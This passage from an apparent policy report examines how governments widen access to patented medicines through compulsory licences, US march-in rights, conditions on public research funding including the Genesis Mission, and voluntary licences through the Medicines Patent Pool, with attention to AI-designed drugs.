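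Colombia's licence for the HIV drug dolutegravir is the best recent example. The seller, ViiV Healthcare, had let generic makers supply many poorer countries but not Colombia. ViiV's drug cost about $1,224 per patient per year there in 2023, while a regional purchasing fund could get the generic for $44, according to Third World Resurgence. The government declared a public interest in October 2023, issued the licence in April 2024 and received its first shipment in February 2025. Make Medicines Affordable's *Colombia Secures Landmark Ruling on HIV Drug Access* (2026) cites a government report of nearly 820,000 bottles bought by August 2025. At 30 tablets a bottle, that is enough to treat about 68,000 people for a year.

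ViiV and its partner Shionogi argued before the Andean Community's court that the licence had no clear end date. The court unanimously rejected the claim in April 2026, holding that a public-interest licence can last as long as objective, verifiable conditions justify it. Three other challenges are still before Colombian courts.

Some licences have more to do with local industry than with access. In November 2026, a Russian appeal court reportedly granted the drug maker Promomed a licence on dolutegravir, which a lower court had refused in July. According to ITPCru's *Russia* (2026), Promomed had warned that Russia's dependence on companies from "unfriendly" countries could cause shortages, but the health ministry said supplies were sufficient. Promomed had proposed a royalty of 1.7%. The court has not yet published its reasons, and nobody knows whether the price will fall.

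### Retaliation

Companies and their home governments have sometimes retaliated against countries that issue these licences. In early 2007, Thailand issued a licence on Kaletra, an HIV drug from the American company Abbott. Abbott responded by withdrawing its applications to register seven new medicines in Thailand, including a version of Kaletra that didn't need refrigeration. Patients can't buy a drug that its maker won't register, and a generic maker may have no local approval to rely on. Abbott soon cut Kaletra's price for Thailand and about 40 other countries, so patients elsewhere gained from the dispute.

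The United States put Thailand on its priority list of countries with weak patent protection that year. It also ended duty-free access for some Thai exports, though American officials attributed this to ordinary trade rules.

Pressure can also keep a government from issuing a licence at all. When Colombia considered overriding the patent on the leukaemia drug imatinib in 2016, it faced pressure from Switzerland and the United States, including a threat over American support for its peace process. It ordered a price cut of about 44% instead. South Africa did much to bring about the Doha Declaration but had still not issued a licence 16 years later, and SECTION27's *The Promise of Doha* blames this in part on American pressure.

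### Threats that lowered prices

Compulsory licensing has some effect beyond the licences that governments issue. Dunn, ’t Hoen and colleagues (2026), in *TRIPS flexibilities help change policy and practice to increase access to medicines*, found 149 cases between 2001 and 2024 in which a government issued or announced a compulsory licence, or someone formally asked for one. Governments went ahead in 91 of these cases, 49 ended without a licence, and nine were still pending.

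In 23 of the 49 cases, the patent owner had offered something instead: a discount in 14, a voluntary licence in eight and a donation in one. During the anthrax attacks of 2001, the American health secretary threatened to buy generic versions of Bayer's antibiotic Cipro, and Bayer cut the government's price by about half. Novartis supplied imatinib free to patients in Thailand's main public insurance scheme after the government prepared a licence.

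These figures don't prove that the threat caused every discount, since some companies might have lowered their prices anyway. They also leave out threats governments made privately. Several of the researchers work with Medicines Law & Policy, which favours wider use of these powers, but they removed 23 reported cases they could not confirm.

Threats from patients have been less effective. Campaigners prompted 32 of the 149 cases, and governments issued a licence in only three of them. Eight others led to a discount or donation. Two of the discounts were on cystic fibrosis drugs from Vertex, which has charged hundreds of thousands of dollars a year per patient in many rich countries.

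Governments have also become less likely to go through with a licence. They did so in 70% of cases up to 2016 and a third of those since, although a quarter of the newer cases are still pending. Rich countries accounted for 54% of cases between 2015 and 2024, up from 15% in the previous decade. Many of these cases were requests that governments never granted, though Medicines Law & Policy's *Legal tools that lower medicines prices have expanded access to medicines* describes them as issued licences. Over the whole period, rich countries went ahead in 42% of cases and developing countries in 65%.

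### Supplying countries that cannot make the drug

A country without a drug industry can license imports, but it still needs a supplier. If the drug is also patented in India, an Indian company needs a licence there as well, and Article 31 requires production under that licence to be mainly for the Indian market. WTO members created an exception for such cases in 2003 and later added it to TRIPS as Article 31bis. It lets a country license production for export to an eligible importing country. The royalty depends on the drug's value to the importing country, and the patent owner receives it only once.

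Dunn and colleagues found five cases under this system, and only one produced any drugs. Canada licensed a generic HIV combination for Rwanda in 2007, and the process took nearly four years. Requests to export a cancer drug, a flu drug and a COVID-19 vaccine failed, mainly because Canadian law requires the government to add a product to an official list first. Bolivia wanted the vaccine in 2021 but never got it through this route.

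Countries usually look for a supplier in a place where the drug has no patent, or buy from a generic maker that already has the patent owner's permission to make it for other countries. Licences from the Medicines Patent Pool allow these makers to supply a country the licence doesn't cover if that country issues a compulsory licence. It would be much harder for a country to copy a new drug that only the patent owner makes.

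### Government use in the United States

A federal law, 28 U.S.C. § 1498, lets the American government use any patented invention, or authorise a contractor to use it, without asking the owner. The owner cannot stop the contractor but can sue the government for "reasonable and entire compensation". The Defense Department used this power in the 1960s to buy cheap antibiotics from Italy.

In the summer of 2020, doctors had to ration the COVID-19 drug remdesivir. The Engelberg Center, a research group at New York University, argues that patents worsened the shortage by keeping out other manufacturers, and that section 1498 could have helped. In 2022, eight public interest groups and several members of Congress urged the health secretary to use existing powers to lower drug prices, according to FDLI's *Section 1498(A) is Not a Rx to Reduce Drug Prices*. The department did not adopt the idea.

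The dispute is partly about which purchases the law covers. The patent scholar Mossoff (2024) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that professors and activists had misread the law as a power to lower drug prices. It covers inventions used "by or for" the United States, which plainly includes drugs that the army or a veterans' hospital buys. Medicare mostly pays private insurers, which reimburse private pharmacies, so the case that the law covers its purchases is much weaker.

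Compensation could also remove the savings. The drug in the earlier royalty example costs $500 a year to make and sells for $10,250. If the government bought generics at $500 and a court awarded the owner 10% of the original price, the total would be $1,525 per patient. If the court instead awarded all of the owner's lost profit, $9,750, the total would be $10,250, the same as before. The campaign group Knowledge Ecology International (KEI) supports using section 1498 but wants a better legal basis for compulsory licences. It points to a 2015 proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders to set more favourable compensation terms for veterans' medicines.

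### Europe's crisis licence

European countries have their own compulsory licensing laws, but a national licence covers only one country. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2645* (2025) created a licence that covers all EU members. Legislators adopted it on 16 December 2025, and it took effect on 19 January 2026, according to Chambers' *New EU regulation on compulsory licenses in crisis or emergency situations*.

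The European Commission can grant this licence only after the EU has formally declared a crisis, and only if voluntary agreements and other measures cannot secure supplies. The licence covers patents, published applications and the certificates that extend patents. It sets a maximum quantity, forbids exports and ends automatically with the crisis. The Commission decides the royalty, taking into account any public money that helped develop the invention. Its 2023 proposal capped the royalty at 4% of the licensee's revenue, but the final text has no cap.

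A high price alone is not a crisis under these rules, so they would not help Europeans who could not get a patented drug for lung fibrosis or psoriasis. A national government could still issue a licence under its own law.

### Regulatory exclusivity

A generic maker with a licence on the patent still needs regulatory approval to sell the drug. Suppose a European country issued a licence on the hypothetical drug from the earlier timeline in year 12, two years after approval. Under current rules, a generic maker could not apply using the originator's trial data until year 18 or sell its copy until year 20, so the licence would be useless for eight years. In the United States, the basic exclusivity would hold back a generic until about year 16, even if the government had authorised its manufacture.

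TRIPS does not require this delay. It protects secret trial data from "unfair commercial use" but sets no period of exclusivity. El Said (2025) explains in *Patent linkage, data exclusivity and public health* that the United States and the EU have spread exclusivity periods through trade agreements. Some agreements also include patent linkage, which stops a regulator from approving a generic while the drug is under patent. Like Garrison, El Said thinks AI's savings justify reopening the debate about how long exclusivity should last.

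Dunn and colleagues recommend that governments write an exception into their drug laws that waives exclusivity whenever they issue a compulsory licence. The EU's crisis regulation acknowledges the problem in its preamble but leaves the solution to separate drug legislation.

Exclusivity mattered less in the cases where licensing worked. Dolutegravir first went on the market in 2013, more than ten years before generics arrived in Colombia. Exclusivity is more likely to be a problem for countries that want to license a drug soon after its launch.

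### Know-how

Generic makers can usually work out how to produce a pill without the patent owner's help, although Brazil's public laboratory took nearly two years to supply its own efavirenz.

Biologics are harder to copy, because a patent may include an antibody's sequence without the cell line or all the details of the manufacturing process. A company that wanted to make a biosimilar would have to develop its own process and then show that its product closely matched the original.

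The cost of developing a biosimilar is hard to recover in one country. If development cost $100 million and the licensed market had 10,000 patients for five years, the company would need $2,000 per patient per year to recover that sum, before paying for manufacturing, a royalty or investors' returns. Development can also take so long that the patent has nearly expired by the time the biosimilar is ready. A group of countries that issued licences together would offer a larger market.

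COVID-19 vaccines showed how much know-how matters. Moderna promised in 2020 not to enforce its vaccine patents during the pandemic, but didn't share its manufacturing methods with the WHO's project in South Africa. By early 2022, scientists there had made a small laboratory batch based on Moderna's published sequence. Turning that into a tested, approved vaccine was much more work, and by then vaccines were no longer scarce.

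A government could in principle order a company to share what it knows. Dunn and colleagues want licences to override secrecy where necessary, but the EU's regulation does not require companies to disclose trade secrets. Preiss (2025), in *Trade secret guardrails toughened in EU’s agreement on crisis licensing bill*, called this a win for companies such as Pfizer and Moderna. Forcing disclosure would also be difficult because some know-how is unwritten and only the staff who run the factory have it. Paying the company to train another manufacturer seems more likely to work.

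### The effect on research

The best-known evidence that compulsory licences need not harm innovation comes from the First World War, when the United States confiscated German-owned patents and licensed many of the chemical ones to American companies. In a 2012 paper, the economists Petra Moser and Alessandra Voena compared the fields of chemistry covered by these licences with similar fields that were not. American inventors patented about 20% more in the licensed fields. Much of the increase took a decade or more to appear, which suggests that companies needed time to learn from the German technology.

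Moser, Joerg Baten and Nicola Bianchi later found that the German owners patented about 30% more in fields where the United States had licensed their inventions. The economists thought new competition had pushed the owners to invent more.

Neither study shows what would happen if governments routinely licensed new drugs. The German companies had already made their inventions and could not have planned for the war, whereas a drug company considers the risk of a licence before deciding whether to pay for trials. The studies also counted patents, which are a poor measure of useful medicines. Most chemical inventions of the time did not need large trials, and German companies still had their home market.

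There is less evidence from drugs. In 2003 the law professor Colleen Chien examined six cases in which drug companies had to license their patents, mostly to settle American competition cases, and found no consistent fall in their research. From 1969 Canada routinely let generic makers import copies of patented drugs for a 4% royalty, and a government commission estimated that this saved Canadians at least C$211 million in 1983. Parliament ended the system in 1993. Canada was only about 2% of the world market, so the system gave companies little reason to change their research.

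Correa (2018) notes in *Flexibilities provided by the Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights* that yearly approvals of new medicines fell after TRIPS strengthened patents around the world. This decline is weak evidence that patents do not encourage research, because companies had begun work on most of those medicines years earlier.

The harm to research probably depends most on the size of the market. Suppose a country that provides 1% of the industry's revenue licensed every patented drug and companies lost all of that income. The lower of the two estimates is that research falls by 0.23% for each 1% of revenue lost. At that rate, companies would develop about one fewer drug every nine years if the FDA would otherwise approve 50 a year. The same policy in the United States, which supplies about half of the industry's profits, would do far more damage. Routine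 licences on drugs for diseases such as tuberculosis would also do far more damage, because most of the patients live in the countries that would issue the licences.

### Licences on AI-designed drugs

A government's right to license a patented drug under Article 31 is the same whether a chemist or an AI model proposed the molecule. But a law that automatically licensed every AI-discovered drug would probably breach the rule that governments must consider each case on its merits. Using AI to cut research costs would not automatically lower the royalty, because the government has to consider the economic value of the licence rather than what the owner spent.

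If an AI supplier also held rights in the patent, a generic maker might have to ask both the supplier and the drug company for permission before applying for a compulsory licence. Government use avoids most of this difficulty, because TRIPS does not require a patent search or prior negotiation when the use is public and non-commercial.

A neglected part of Article 31 lets a government license an earlier patent to the owner of a newer one if the newer invention is an important technical advance of considerable economic significance. The earlier owner is then entitled to a licence on the newer patent. This provision may become more useful because AI firms tend to patent whole families of barely tested molecules, so a company could design a better drug that still fell within someone else's claims. It could allow a second company to develop a good molecule patented by a start-up that had run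 out of money, though the second company would still need its own patent on the improvement.

Thin patents would also give generic makers less to work from, because they seldom describe a specific formulation. AI tools that plan chemical syntheses could make up for some of that with pills, but they would help less with an antibody like GB-0895, because its sequence is the easy part to copy.

The largest difference for the next few years is that these drugs are new. Colombia waited 16 months between declaring a public interest and receiving its first shipment of dolutegravir, even though it could buy the drug from companies already making it. Nobody makes a generic of rentosertib. If the drug succeeds, a government that licensed it at launch would have to find a manufacturer willing to develop a copy for a fairly small number of patients, many of whom could not wait long.

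## What can governments require of publicly funded cures?

A government that pays for some of the research behind a drug can attach conditions to the funding. In the United States, these conditions come mainly from the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, which lets universities, companies and other recipients of federal research money keep the patents on what they invent. They must report each invention to the agency that funded it and disclose the federal support in the patent. The government may use the invention for its own purposes without paying a royalty.

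The agency also keeps march-in rights. It can require the patent owner, or a company with an exclusive licence, to license the invention to someone else, and if they refuse it can grant the licence itself. It needs one of four grounds to do this. *Information on Draft Guidance to Assert Government Rights Based on Price* (2026), from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, sets them out. The last column shows how a 2023 government draft would have treated prices.

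| Ground | When it applies | Would price have counted under the 2023 draft? |
|---|---|---|
| Practical application | Nobody has taken effective steps to put the invention to use, or is likely to soon | Yes, if the price or other terms were unreasonable |
| Health or safety | The owner and its licensees are not reasonably meeting a need | Yes, if the price was extreme and exploited the need |
| Public use | The owner is not meeting federal rules on public use | No |
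| American manufacturing | An exclusive licensee has not agreed to manufacture in the United States, or has broken its agreement | No |

The argument over prices is about the act's definition of practical application, which requires making an invention's benefits "available to the public on reasonable terms". Campaigners argue that an unaffordable drug does not meet this requirement. The act's sponsors, former senators Birch Bayh and Bob Dole, wrote in 2002 that they had not meant the government to set prices, though their recollections would not bind a court. No judge has settled the question, because no agency has ever used the power.

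### Two petitions

Anyone can ask an agency to march in, but the agency decides whether to start. The HIV drug ritonavir, which Abbott developed partly with a federal grant, is a typical case. Doctors mostly use it in small doses to raise the level of other HIV drugs in the blood. In December 2003, Abbott raised the American price of a 100-milligram capsule from $1.71 to $8.57, which increased the yearly cost of one capsule a day from about $620 to $3,130. Abbott did not raise the price of Kaletra, its own pill combining ritonavir with another HIV drug, so the increase affected patients who took ritonavir with rival companies' drugs.

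A non-profit group called Essential Inventions petitioned the government in January 2004 to let generic makers use the patents. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, held a public meeting in May and refused the petition that summer. It reasoned that Abbott had put the invention to use by selling ritonavir since 1996, and that the evidence did not show an unmet health need. It thought prices were a matter for Congress.

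NIH never opened a formal proceeding. If it had, it would have notified Abbott, considered the company's reply and, if the two disagreed about the facts, held a hearing with lawyers and witnesses. Abbott could then have appealed to a federal court. If an agency acts on health grounds, its licence can take effect during the appeal, but if it acts for lack of practical application, the ground that best fits a high price, the licence must wait until all appeals have ended.

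The prostate cancer drug enzalutamide, sold as Xtandi, was a stronger case for march-in because its price was much higher in the United States than elsewhere. Petitioners traced three patents on it to University of California research funded by grants from the health and defence departments. GAO reports that Xtandi could cost up to $178,000 a year without insurance. One supporter of march-in told GAO that it cost some Americans around $190,000 in 2022, compared with $30,000 to $57,000 in other rich countries.

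The two departments turned down several petitions. In its final refusal, in March 2023, the health department wrote that Xtandi was widely available. It also doubted that march-in would lower the price, given the length of the proceedings and the time left on the patents.

Neither reason is very convincing. If a drug only has to be on the market, its maker can charge any price at which it still sells. The point about time was fair in 2023, when the main patent had about four years left, but campaigners had first petitioned in 2016, when it had 11. Medicare has since negotiated a lower price for Xtandi, which takes effect in 2027.

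Marching in is difficult even when a drug is scarce. In 2010, patients with Fabry disease, a rare inherited disorder, petitioned NIH to march in after contamination at a Genzyme factory led to rationing of their drug, Fabrazyme. NIH refused because no other manufacturer could have won FDA approval in time to help. Approval would probably also take too long for another manufacturer of an antibody such as GB-0895.

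In all, agencies have received about a dozen petitions and refused every one. Several people GAO interviewed still thought the power useful, because the threat of its use encourages patent owners to bring inventions to market.

### The 2023 draft and the threat to Harvard

In January 2021, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the Bayh-Dole regulations, proposed to bar agencies from marching in on the basis of price alone. The Biden administration dropped that provision. According to KEI's *NIST Draft Guidance on Exercising March-In Rights*, the administration announced a review of march-in policy alongside the last Xtandi refusal. NIST published the resulting draft in December 2023.

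The draft would have let agencies consider price, but it did not define an unreasonable price, so Xtandi's makers could not have used it to tell whether $178,000 a year was too much. Three of its eight hypothetical examples were about developing drugs, but price came up only in the examples about water purification and respiratory masks, both set in emergencies.

About 91% of the 51,762 comments that GAO analysed supported the draft. That share is a poor measure of informed opinion, because 98% of the comments copied one of nine templates, and 42,587 copied the same one. Of the 1,022 comments that people wrote themselves, 656 supported the draft and 366 opposed it. All 52 comments from universities opposed it. Many of the universities feared that companies would stop licensing university inventions if an agency could later object to the price.

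Some officials at the agencies that drafted the guidance also disagreed with including price. NIST told the auditors that there was too little consensus, and as of December 2025 it had no timetable for finishing. The law firm Jones Day still described the guidance as unfinalised in *Unintended Consequences* (March 2026). The Trump administration had not withdrawn the draft either, according to the American Institute of Physics.

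The administration has threatened to march in for other reasons. On 8 August 2025, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Harvard accusing it of breaking the terms of its federal research funding. According to The Standard's *Harvard patents targeted by Trump administration*, he said his department had begun a march-in process and might take ownership of the university's patents or license them to others. March-in leads to a licence, while taking ownership is a separate power that an agency can use if, for example, a university fails to report an invention on time.

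*March-In Rights Revisited*, a newsletter from the law firm Quarles, lists Harvard's alleged breaches as late reporting, neglect of American manufacturing and failure to put inventions to use, none of which concerned prices. The administration was in a wider dispute with Harvard at the time, and the Bayh-Dole Coalition, which defends the act, replied that the government should apply its rules evenly, according to IPWatchdog's *Lutnick Warns Harvard of Plan to March In on Patents* (2025). As of February 2026, no agency had completed a march-in.

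Lutnick also suggested that taxpayers should receive half the benefit of patents from research they fund. *Abandoning Bayh-Dole Endangers U.S. Innovation* (Allen, 2026) criticizes a similar idea, that Washington should manage its research like a venture fund. Whatever its effect on innovation, a share of royalties would raise money for the government but would not make any drug cheaper.

### How few drugs march-in could reach

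In a 2023 study, Ekaterina Galkina Cleary and colleagues linked NIH funding to published research behind 354 of the 356 drugs that the FDA approved from 2010 to 2019. But most of that research was about the drug's target, and a discovery about a target seldom gives the government rights to a molecule that a company designs later.

Far fewer drugs have a patent on a publicly funded invention. An academic study that GAO summarises covered 883 drugs approved between 1985 and 2022. Of these, 68 (8%) had at least one patent that disclosed federal funding, and all the patents on 18 (2%) did.

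March-in applies only to the publicly funded patents. If a university owns the compound patent and a company owns a later patent on the tablet, a generic maker with a march-in licence still has to avoid or defeat the company's patent. Health department researchers found 63 products, sold under 39 drug names or ingredients, with at least one unexpired publicly funded patent. Fifty of the 63 also had private patents. A company can therefore make march-in less useful by adding its own patent, and the typical drug now has several patents.

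These counts may be slightly low, since some patent owners fail to disclose federal funding. But march-in, like a compulsory licence, leaves regulatory exclusivity in place, so even a drug subject to march-in might have no generic for years.

AI could further reduce the share of drugs that march-in rights cover. Suppose a university finds a promising target with a federal grant, and a company then designs the molecule with its own software. The government would normally have no march-in rights over the company's patent. Even if the university designed the molecule itself, march-in rights would be of no use if a court found that no human had invented it, because there would be no valid patent to license.

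### The reasonable-pricing clause

In 1989, NIH tried the more direct approach of adding a pricing clause to its agreements, after protests over the cost of AZT, the first HIV drug, which government scientists had helped to test. The clause applied to exclusive licences and to joint research agreements between companies and NIH's own laboratories. It called for a reasonable relationship between a drug's price, the public investment in it and the public's health needs, and allowed NIH to ask companies for evidence of that relationship.

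The cancer drug Taxol is the best-known product of this period. NIH had paid for much of its early development and signed a joint agreement with Bristol Myers Squibb in 1991. The clause did little to hold down the price. Congress's auditors calculated in 2003 that Taxol had earned the company more than $9 billion, while NIH had received about $35 million in royalties.

Harold Varmus, then NIH's director, withdrew the clause in April 1995 after a year-long review. He concluded that it had driven companies away from working with government scientists without benefiting the public. The number of new joint agreements then rose sharply, and opponents of pricing conditions have cited the rise ever since.

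Supporters of such conditions reply that much of the increase came from a new, simpler type of agreement, under which companies only supplied research materials. The biotech industry was also growing quickly in the late 1990s. The number of agreements is a poor measure of the number of useful drugs, since a company that declined to work with NIH might have continued its research alone.

Varmus's account of why companies stayed away is believable, because they could not predict what price NIH would accept. The clause created this risk for companies, yet NIH hardly ever used the clause to lower prices. That is a good reason to avoid vague clauses, but it is weaker evidence against a precise one, which a company could take into account before signing.

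### Conditions agreed in advance

Governments can attach precise price conditions to their funding. In a 2023 contract, the health department agreed to provide up to $326 million for Regeneron to develop a COVID-19 antibody, and Regeneron promised that the American list price would not exceed the price in comparable countries. A similar promise for Xtandi would have cut its American price by at least 70%, from $190,000 to no more than $57,000, based on reported 2022 prices. But Xtandi's manufacturer might instead have raised its prices abroad, or delayed selling the drug in countries that insisted on paying less.

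NIH takes a softer approach with its own inventions. Under a policy published in January 2025, a company seeking a commercial licence to an invention from NIH's laboratories must submit a plan for giving patients access to the product. The plan can cover affordability, supply and the needs of neglected groups, but NIH does not set a price. The policy does not apply to the universities that do most NIH-funded research, so it would not have covered Xtandi.

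Bayh-Dole limits what agencies can add to ordinary grants, but an agency may change the usual patent terms in "exceptional circumstances" if that would better serve the act's aims. One of those aims is to protect the public against unreasonable use of inventions. The Department of Energy used this exception in June 2021 to impose stricter requirements for manufacturing in the United States. NIH could try the same approach to improve access to cures, though companies would probably challenge it in court.

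Universities can set conditions themselves when they license a patent. Yale owned a patent on the HIV drug stavudine and had licensed it exclusively to Bristol. In 2001, after Médecins Sans Frontières and Yale students campaigned for cheaper supplies, Bristol said it would not enforce its patent rights in South Africa. Yale had little legal power to demand this because it had signed the licence years before.

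In 2007 a group of American universities published nine licensing principles, which included considering the needs of poorer countries. Dutch university hospitals adopted ten principles for socially responsible licensing in 2019. Both sets are voluntary, and a university that insists on them may lose the deal to one that doesn't. The main advantage of a law, such as the one proposed in Chile's 2026 bill on socially responsible licensing, is that it can hold every university to the same terms. The pandemic agreement that World Health Organization members adopted in May 2025 would also have countries develop policies on access terms in publicly funded research, but only for pandemic products.

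AI complicates these requirements because it makes university molecules easier to replace. If a price condition on a university's molecule would cost a company $100 million, the company might well use AI to design another molecule for the same target at a fraction of that cost. The university's published research would help the company choose the target.

Public money for large trials is much harder to replace. Trials usually account for more than half the cost of developing a drug, so a government that pays for a Phase 3 trial has far more bargaining power than one that paid only for the chemistry. It could ask for a price limit in return without discouraging anyone from using the underlying science.

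### Public data and computing

Most AI models that predict how drugs bind rely heavily on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of molecular structures. A 2019 study by two scientists who work on the archive found that it held structures relevant to 88% of the 210 new drugs approved between 2010 and 2016. But the standard federal patent clause covers only inventions that a funding recipient conceives or first makes during the funded work. A company that downloads public structures to train a model has received no grant, so the Bayh-Dole Act gives the government no rights in its drugs.

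Adding a price condition to the archive now would achieve little because anyone can already copy the data, and partners in Europe and Japan also distribute it. Restrictions would mostly hurt academics and small companies, which have the fewest alternatives, while large companies could keep using the copies they have.

Conditions are better attached to patient data, because its custodians control access and normally require users to sign an agreement. UK Biobank, which holds health and genetic data on half a million people, lets researchers keep their inventions, but its terms have reserved a right to a licence if an owner uses an invention to restrict health care unreasonably. The US government could set similar terms for its own records. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes plans to use federal health studies, childhood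 cancer data and veterans' genetic records with government supercomputers.

Governments could also attach access terms to computing time on public machines. American national laboratories usually charge companies the full cost if they want to keep their results private, and give free time to researchers who publish. The laboratories could offer a lower rate to companies that accept access terms. This would be easier to enforce than a special patent rule for AI-discovered drugs, because the laboratory would have a record of who ran which project. It would work only while companies preferred public machines to a commercial cloud service, either because they were cheaper or because comparable machines were hard to find elsewhere.

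### The Genesis Mission's terms

The Genesis Mission is the largest current opportunity to set such conditions. President Trump created it in November 2025 to apply AI to science, using federal data and supercomputers. His order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), directs the energy secretary to structure partnerships to "maximize public benefit" and calls for clear policies on who owns and licenses inventions, including those from AI-directed experiments. By July 2026, agencies had committed more than $5 billion and the Department of Energy had selected 278 projects. Faster drug discovery was by then one of the programme's official challenges.

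The Department of Energy's *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026) gives the terms offered to award recipients. The *FFDG Prime Contract* (2026) from Fermilab, one of the department's laboratories, has matching terms for subcontractors and sets the usual limit on how long data can stay private.

| Subject | Term |
|---|---|
| Patents | The recipient may keep ownership worldwide |
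| Government use | The government gets a free licence, which extends to developing and sharing AI models for science |
| March-in | The agency keeps the four Bayh-Dole grounds |
| Manufacturing | Products must be made substantially in the United States unless the department grants a waiver |
| Foreign transfers | For two years after the project, the recipient needs approval to give foreign-controlled organisations rights in private data or inventions, under the proprietary-data option |
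| Data and models | Open projects share their results; others can usually keep curated data and models private for up to five years |

The patent and data terms put no limit on the price of a resulting product. They repeat Bayh-Dole's phrase about "reasonable terms", which has never led to a march-in. The department could have asked for more, because it is using a flexible type of contract that falls outside Bayh-Dole's standard rules.

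A recipient that breaks the manufacturing term can lose ownership of all the inventions from its project, without compensation, and the term also binds anyone who later buys or licenses the patents. An access condition could work the same way. For example, it could require that the American price of any drug covered by a project's patents be no higher than the price in other rich countries, with loss of exclusive rights as the penalty.

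Such a condition would still miss many drugs. If a project built a drug-design model and a company later used its own money to find a molecule with it, the molecule would probably not count as an invention made under the award. The contract would have to cover drugs found with the model as well as those found during the project. A funder could put that requirement in the model's licence, much as DeepMind's licence for AlphaFold 3 forbids users to train competing models on its predictions. But a company would accept it only if the public model was clearly better than the alternatives. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the mission's partners, and all three also sell their own models to drug companies.

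The current manufacturing rule could make access worse in poorer countries. Suppose a Genesis project produced a good tuberculosis pill, and its owner wanted to let an Indian company make it cheaply. The owner would need a waiver, and to get one it would have to show that making the pill in the United States was not commercially feasible and that an exception served American interests. The department could avoid this problem by exempting medicines made for sale in poorer countries.

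## Can patent pools and voluntary licences bring cures to poorer countries?

Patent owners can let generic makers sell a drug in poorer countries long before its patent expires. These voluntary licences avoid the legal disputes that compulsory ones often cause, and the owner keeps its sales in rich countries. They have worked very well for HIV pills but less well for most other treatments, and the owner largely decides which countries benefit.

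### How the Medicines Patent Pool works

Unitaid, an international agency that funds new health products for poorer countries, founded the Medicines Patent Pool in 2010. The Pool picks drugs that could do the most for public health and asks their owners for a licence. It then passes the rights to several generic makers, which compete on price. The owner negotiates one contract instead of many, and the Pool checks that the generic makers keep to the terms.

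Each licence lists the countries where the copies may be sold. Mermelstein and Stevens (2021) found in *TRIPS to Where?* that the list usually had 90–100 countries, including all of sub-Saharan Africa. The choice of countries depended mainly on national income and what the patent owner would accept, rather than on how many people were ill. Licences therefore left out some middle-income countries with many HIV or hepatitis C patients, such as Thailand and Malaysia.

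Generic makers licensed by the Medicines Patent Pool pay the patent owner a low royalty or none, and the Pool waives royalties on new versions for children. The makers must meet strict quality standards and keep their copies out of countries that the licence doesn't cover. According to the Pool's *Expanding access to medicines and health technologies* (2026), its licences also waive regulatory exclusivity, which would otherwise delay the copies. The Pool publishes its licences, so anyone can check what an owner agreed to.

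### What the Pool has achieved

The Pool's greatest success is a daily HIV pill that combines dolutegravir with two older drugs. Generic makers have supplied 286 million monthly packs to 108 countries under Pool licences, according to Versaevel, Billette de Villemeur and Dequiedt (2026). That is enough to treat about 23.5 million people for a year.

It is harder to say how much of this would have happened without the Pool. *Projected savings through public health voluntary licences of HIV drugs* (Juneja, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) estimated that the Pool would save $43 for every dollar spent on it. The paper multiplied the number of people with HIV in countries that gained a generic through a Pool licence by the gap between the patent owner's price and the generic price, for the years the drug was still under patent.

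A later model in *The Lancet Public Health* also estimated how many more people would get treatment and how many deaths the licences would prevent as a result. aidsmap's *Voluntary licensing via the Medicines Patent Pool is saving hundreds of thousands* summarises the model's results for dolutegravir, and the Medicines Patent Pool (2021) applied the method to its other licences.

| Estimate | Licences covered | Savings | Deaths averted |
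|---|---|---|---|
| Juneja and colleagues | HIV drugs | $2.3 billion by 2028 | Savings only |
| *Lancet Public Health* model | Dolutegravir | $3.1 billion by 2032 | More than 150,000 by 2032 |
| Medicines Patent Pool, 2021 | All | $3.5 billion by 2030 | 170,000 by 2030 |
| Medicines Patent Pool, 2026 | All | $2.6 billion by 2025 | 170,000 by 2035 |

The Pool or its staff contributed to all four estimates. Each compares actual or expected results with a hypothetical world without the licences, so the estimated savings are too high if patent owners would have licensed generic makers anyway. The Pool's estimate of deaths averted has not grown since 2021, although it now covers five more years.

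The evidence on hepatitis C is more convincing because it rests on what countries did. Mermelstein and Stevens describe a study that compared countries with and without voluntary licences for the new hepatitis C drugs. It found that the licences led to about 54 more people being treated for every 1,000 diagnosed. Patent owners did not choose the licensed countries at random, so other differences between the two groups may explain part of the gain.

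### Why owners agree

Patent owners agree to voluntary licences mostly because they give up very little. Suppose 100,000 people in each of three countries need the drug from the earlier royalty example, which costs $500 a year to make. In each country, demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, but the highest price anyone would pay differs.

| Country | Highest price anyone would pay | Owner's most profitable price | Patients treated at that price | Owner's profit | Patients treated if generics cost $500 |
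|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | $1,000 | $750 | 25,000 | $6 million | 50,000 |
| Middle-income | $5,000 | $2,750 | 45,000 | $101 million | 90,000 |
| Rich | $20,000 | $10,250 | 48,750 | $475 million | 97,500 |

A royalty-free licence in the poor country would cost the owner about 1% of what it earns in the rich country, and twice as many patients would get the drug. Versaevel and colleagues note that owners typically don't sell in the countries that Pool licences cover, so the real loss is often even smaller. The same licence in the middle-income country would cost the owner $101 million, which helps explain why owners leave such countries out.

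A royalty could narrow the gap. If generic makers in the middle-income country paid the owner $500 per patient, they could sell the drug for $1,000. They would reach 80,000 patients instead of 45,000, and the owner would receive $40 million. That would be much better for patients than exclusion, but the owner would still lose 60% of its profit there, so it would need another reason to agree.

One reason for companies to grant voluntary licences is reputation. The Medicines Patent Pool (2025) tells companies that working on fair access helps them keep research staff and affects what they pay to borrow. This is the Pool's own sales pitch, and the claim would be hard to test.

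The threat of a compulsory licence is a better-documented reason for companies to grant voluntary ones. Gilead at first left several middle-income countries out of its hepatitis C licences. After Malaysia issued a compulsory licence on sofosbuvir, the company added Malaysia, Thailand, Ukraine and Belarus, according to *Pathways to ensure universal and affordable access to hepatitis C treatment*. Mermelstein and Stevens cite some critics who worry that companies use voluntary licences to look generous and to discourage governments from using their own powers. The Malaysian case suggests that governments get wider voluntary licences when they are willing to use those powers.

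### Lenacapavir

Patent owners can also license generic makers without going through the Pool, as Gilead did with lenacapavir, a twice-yearly injection to prevent HIV. In one large trial, no women or girls given the injection caught HIV. In another, it cut the risk by 96% among men and gender-diverse people.

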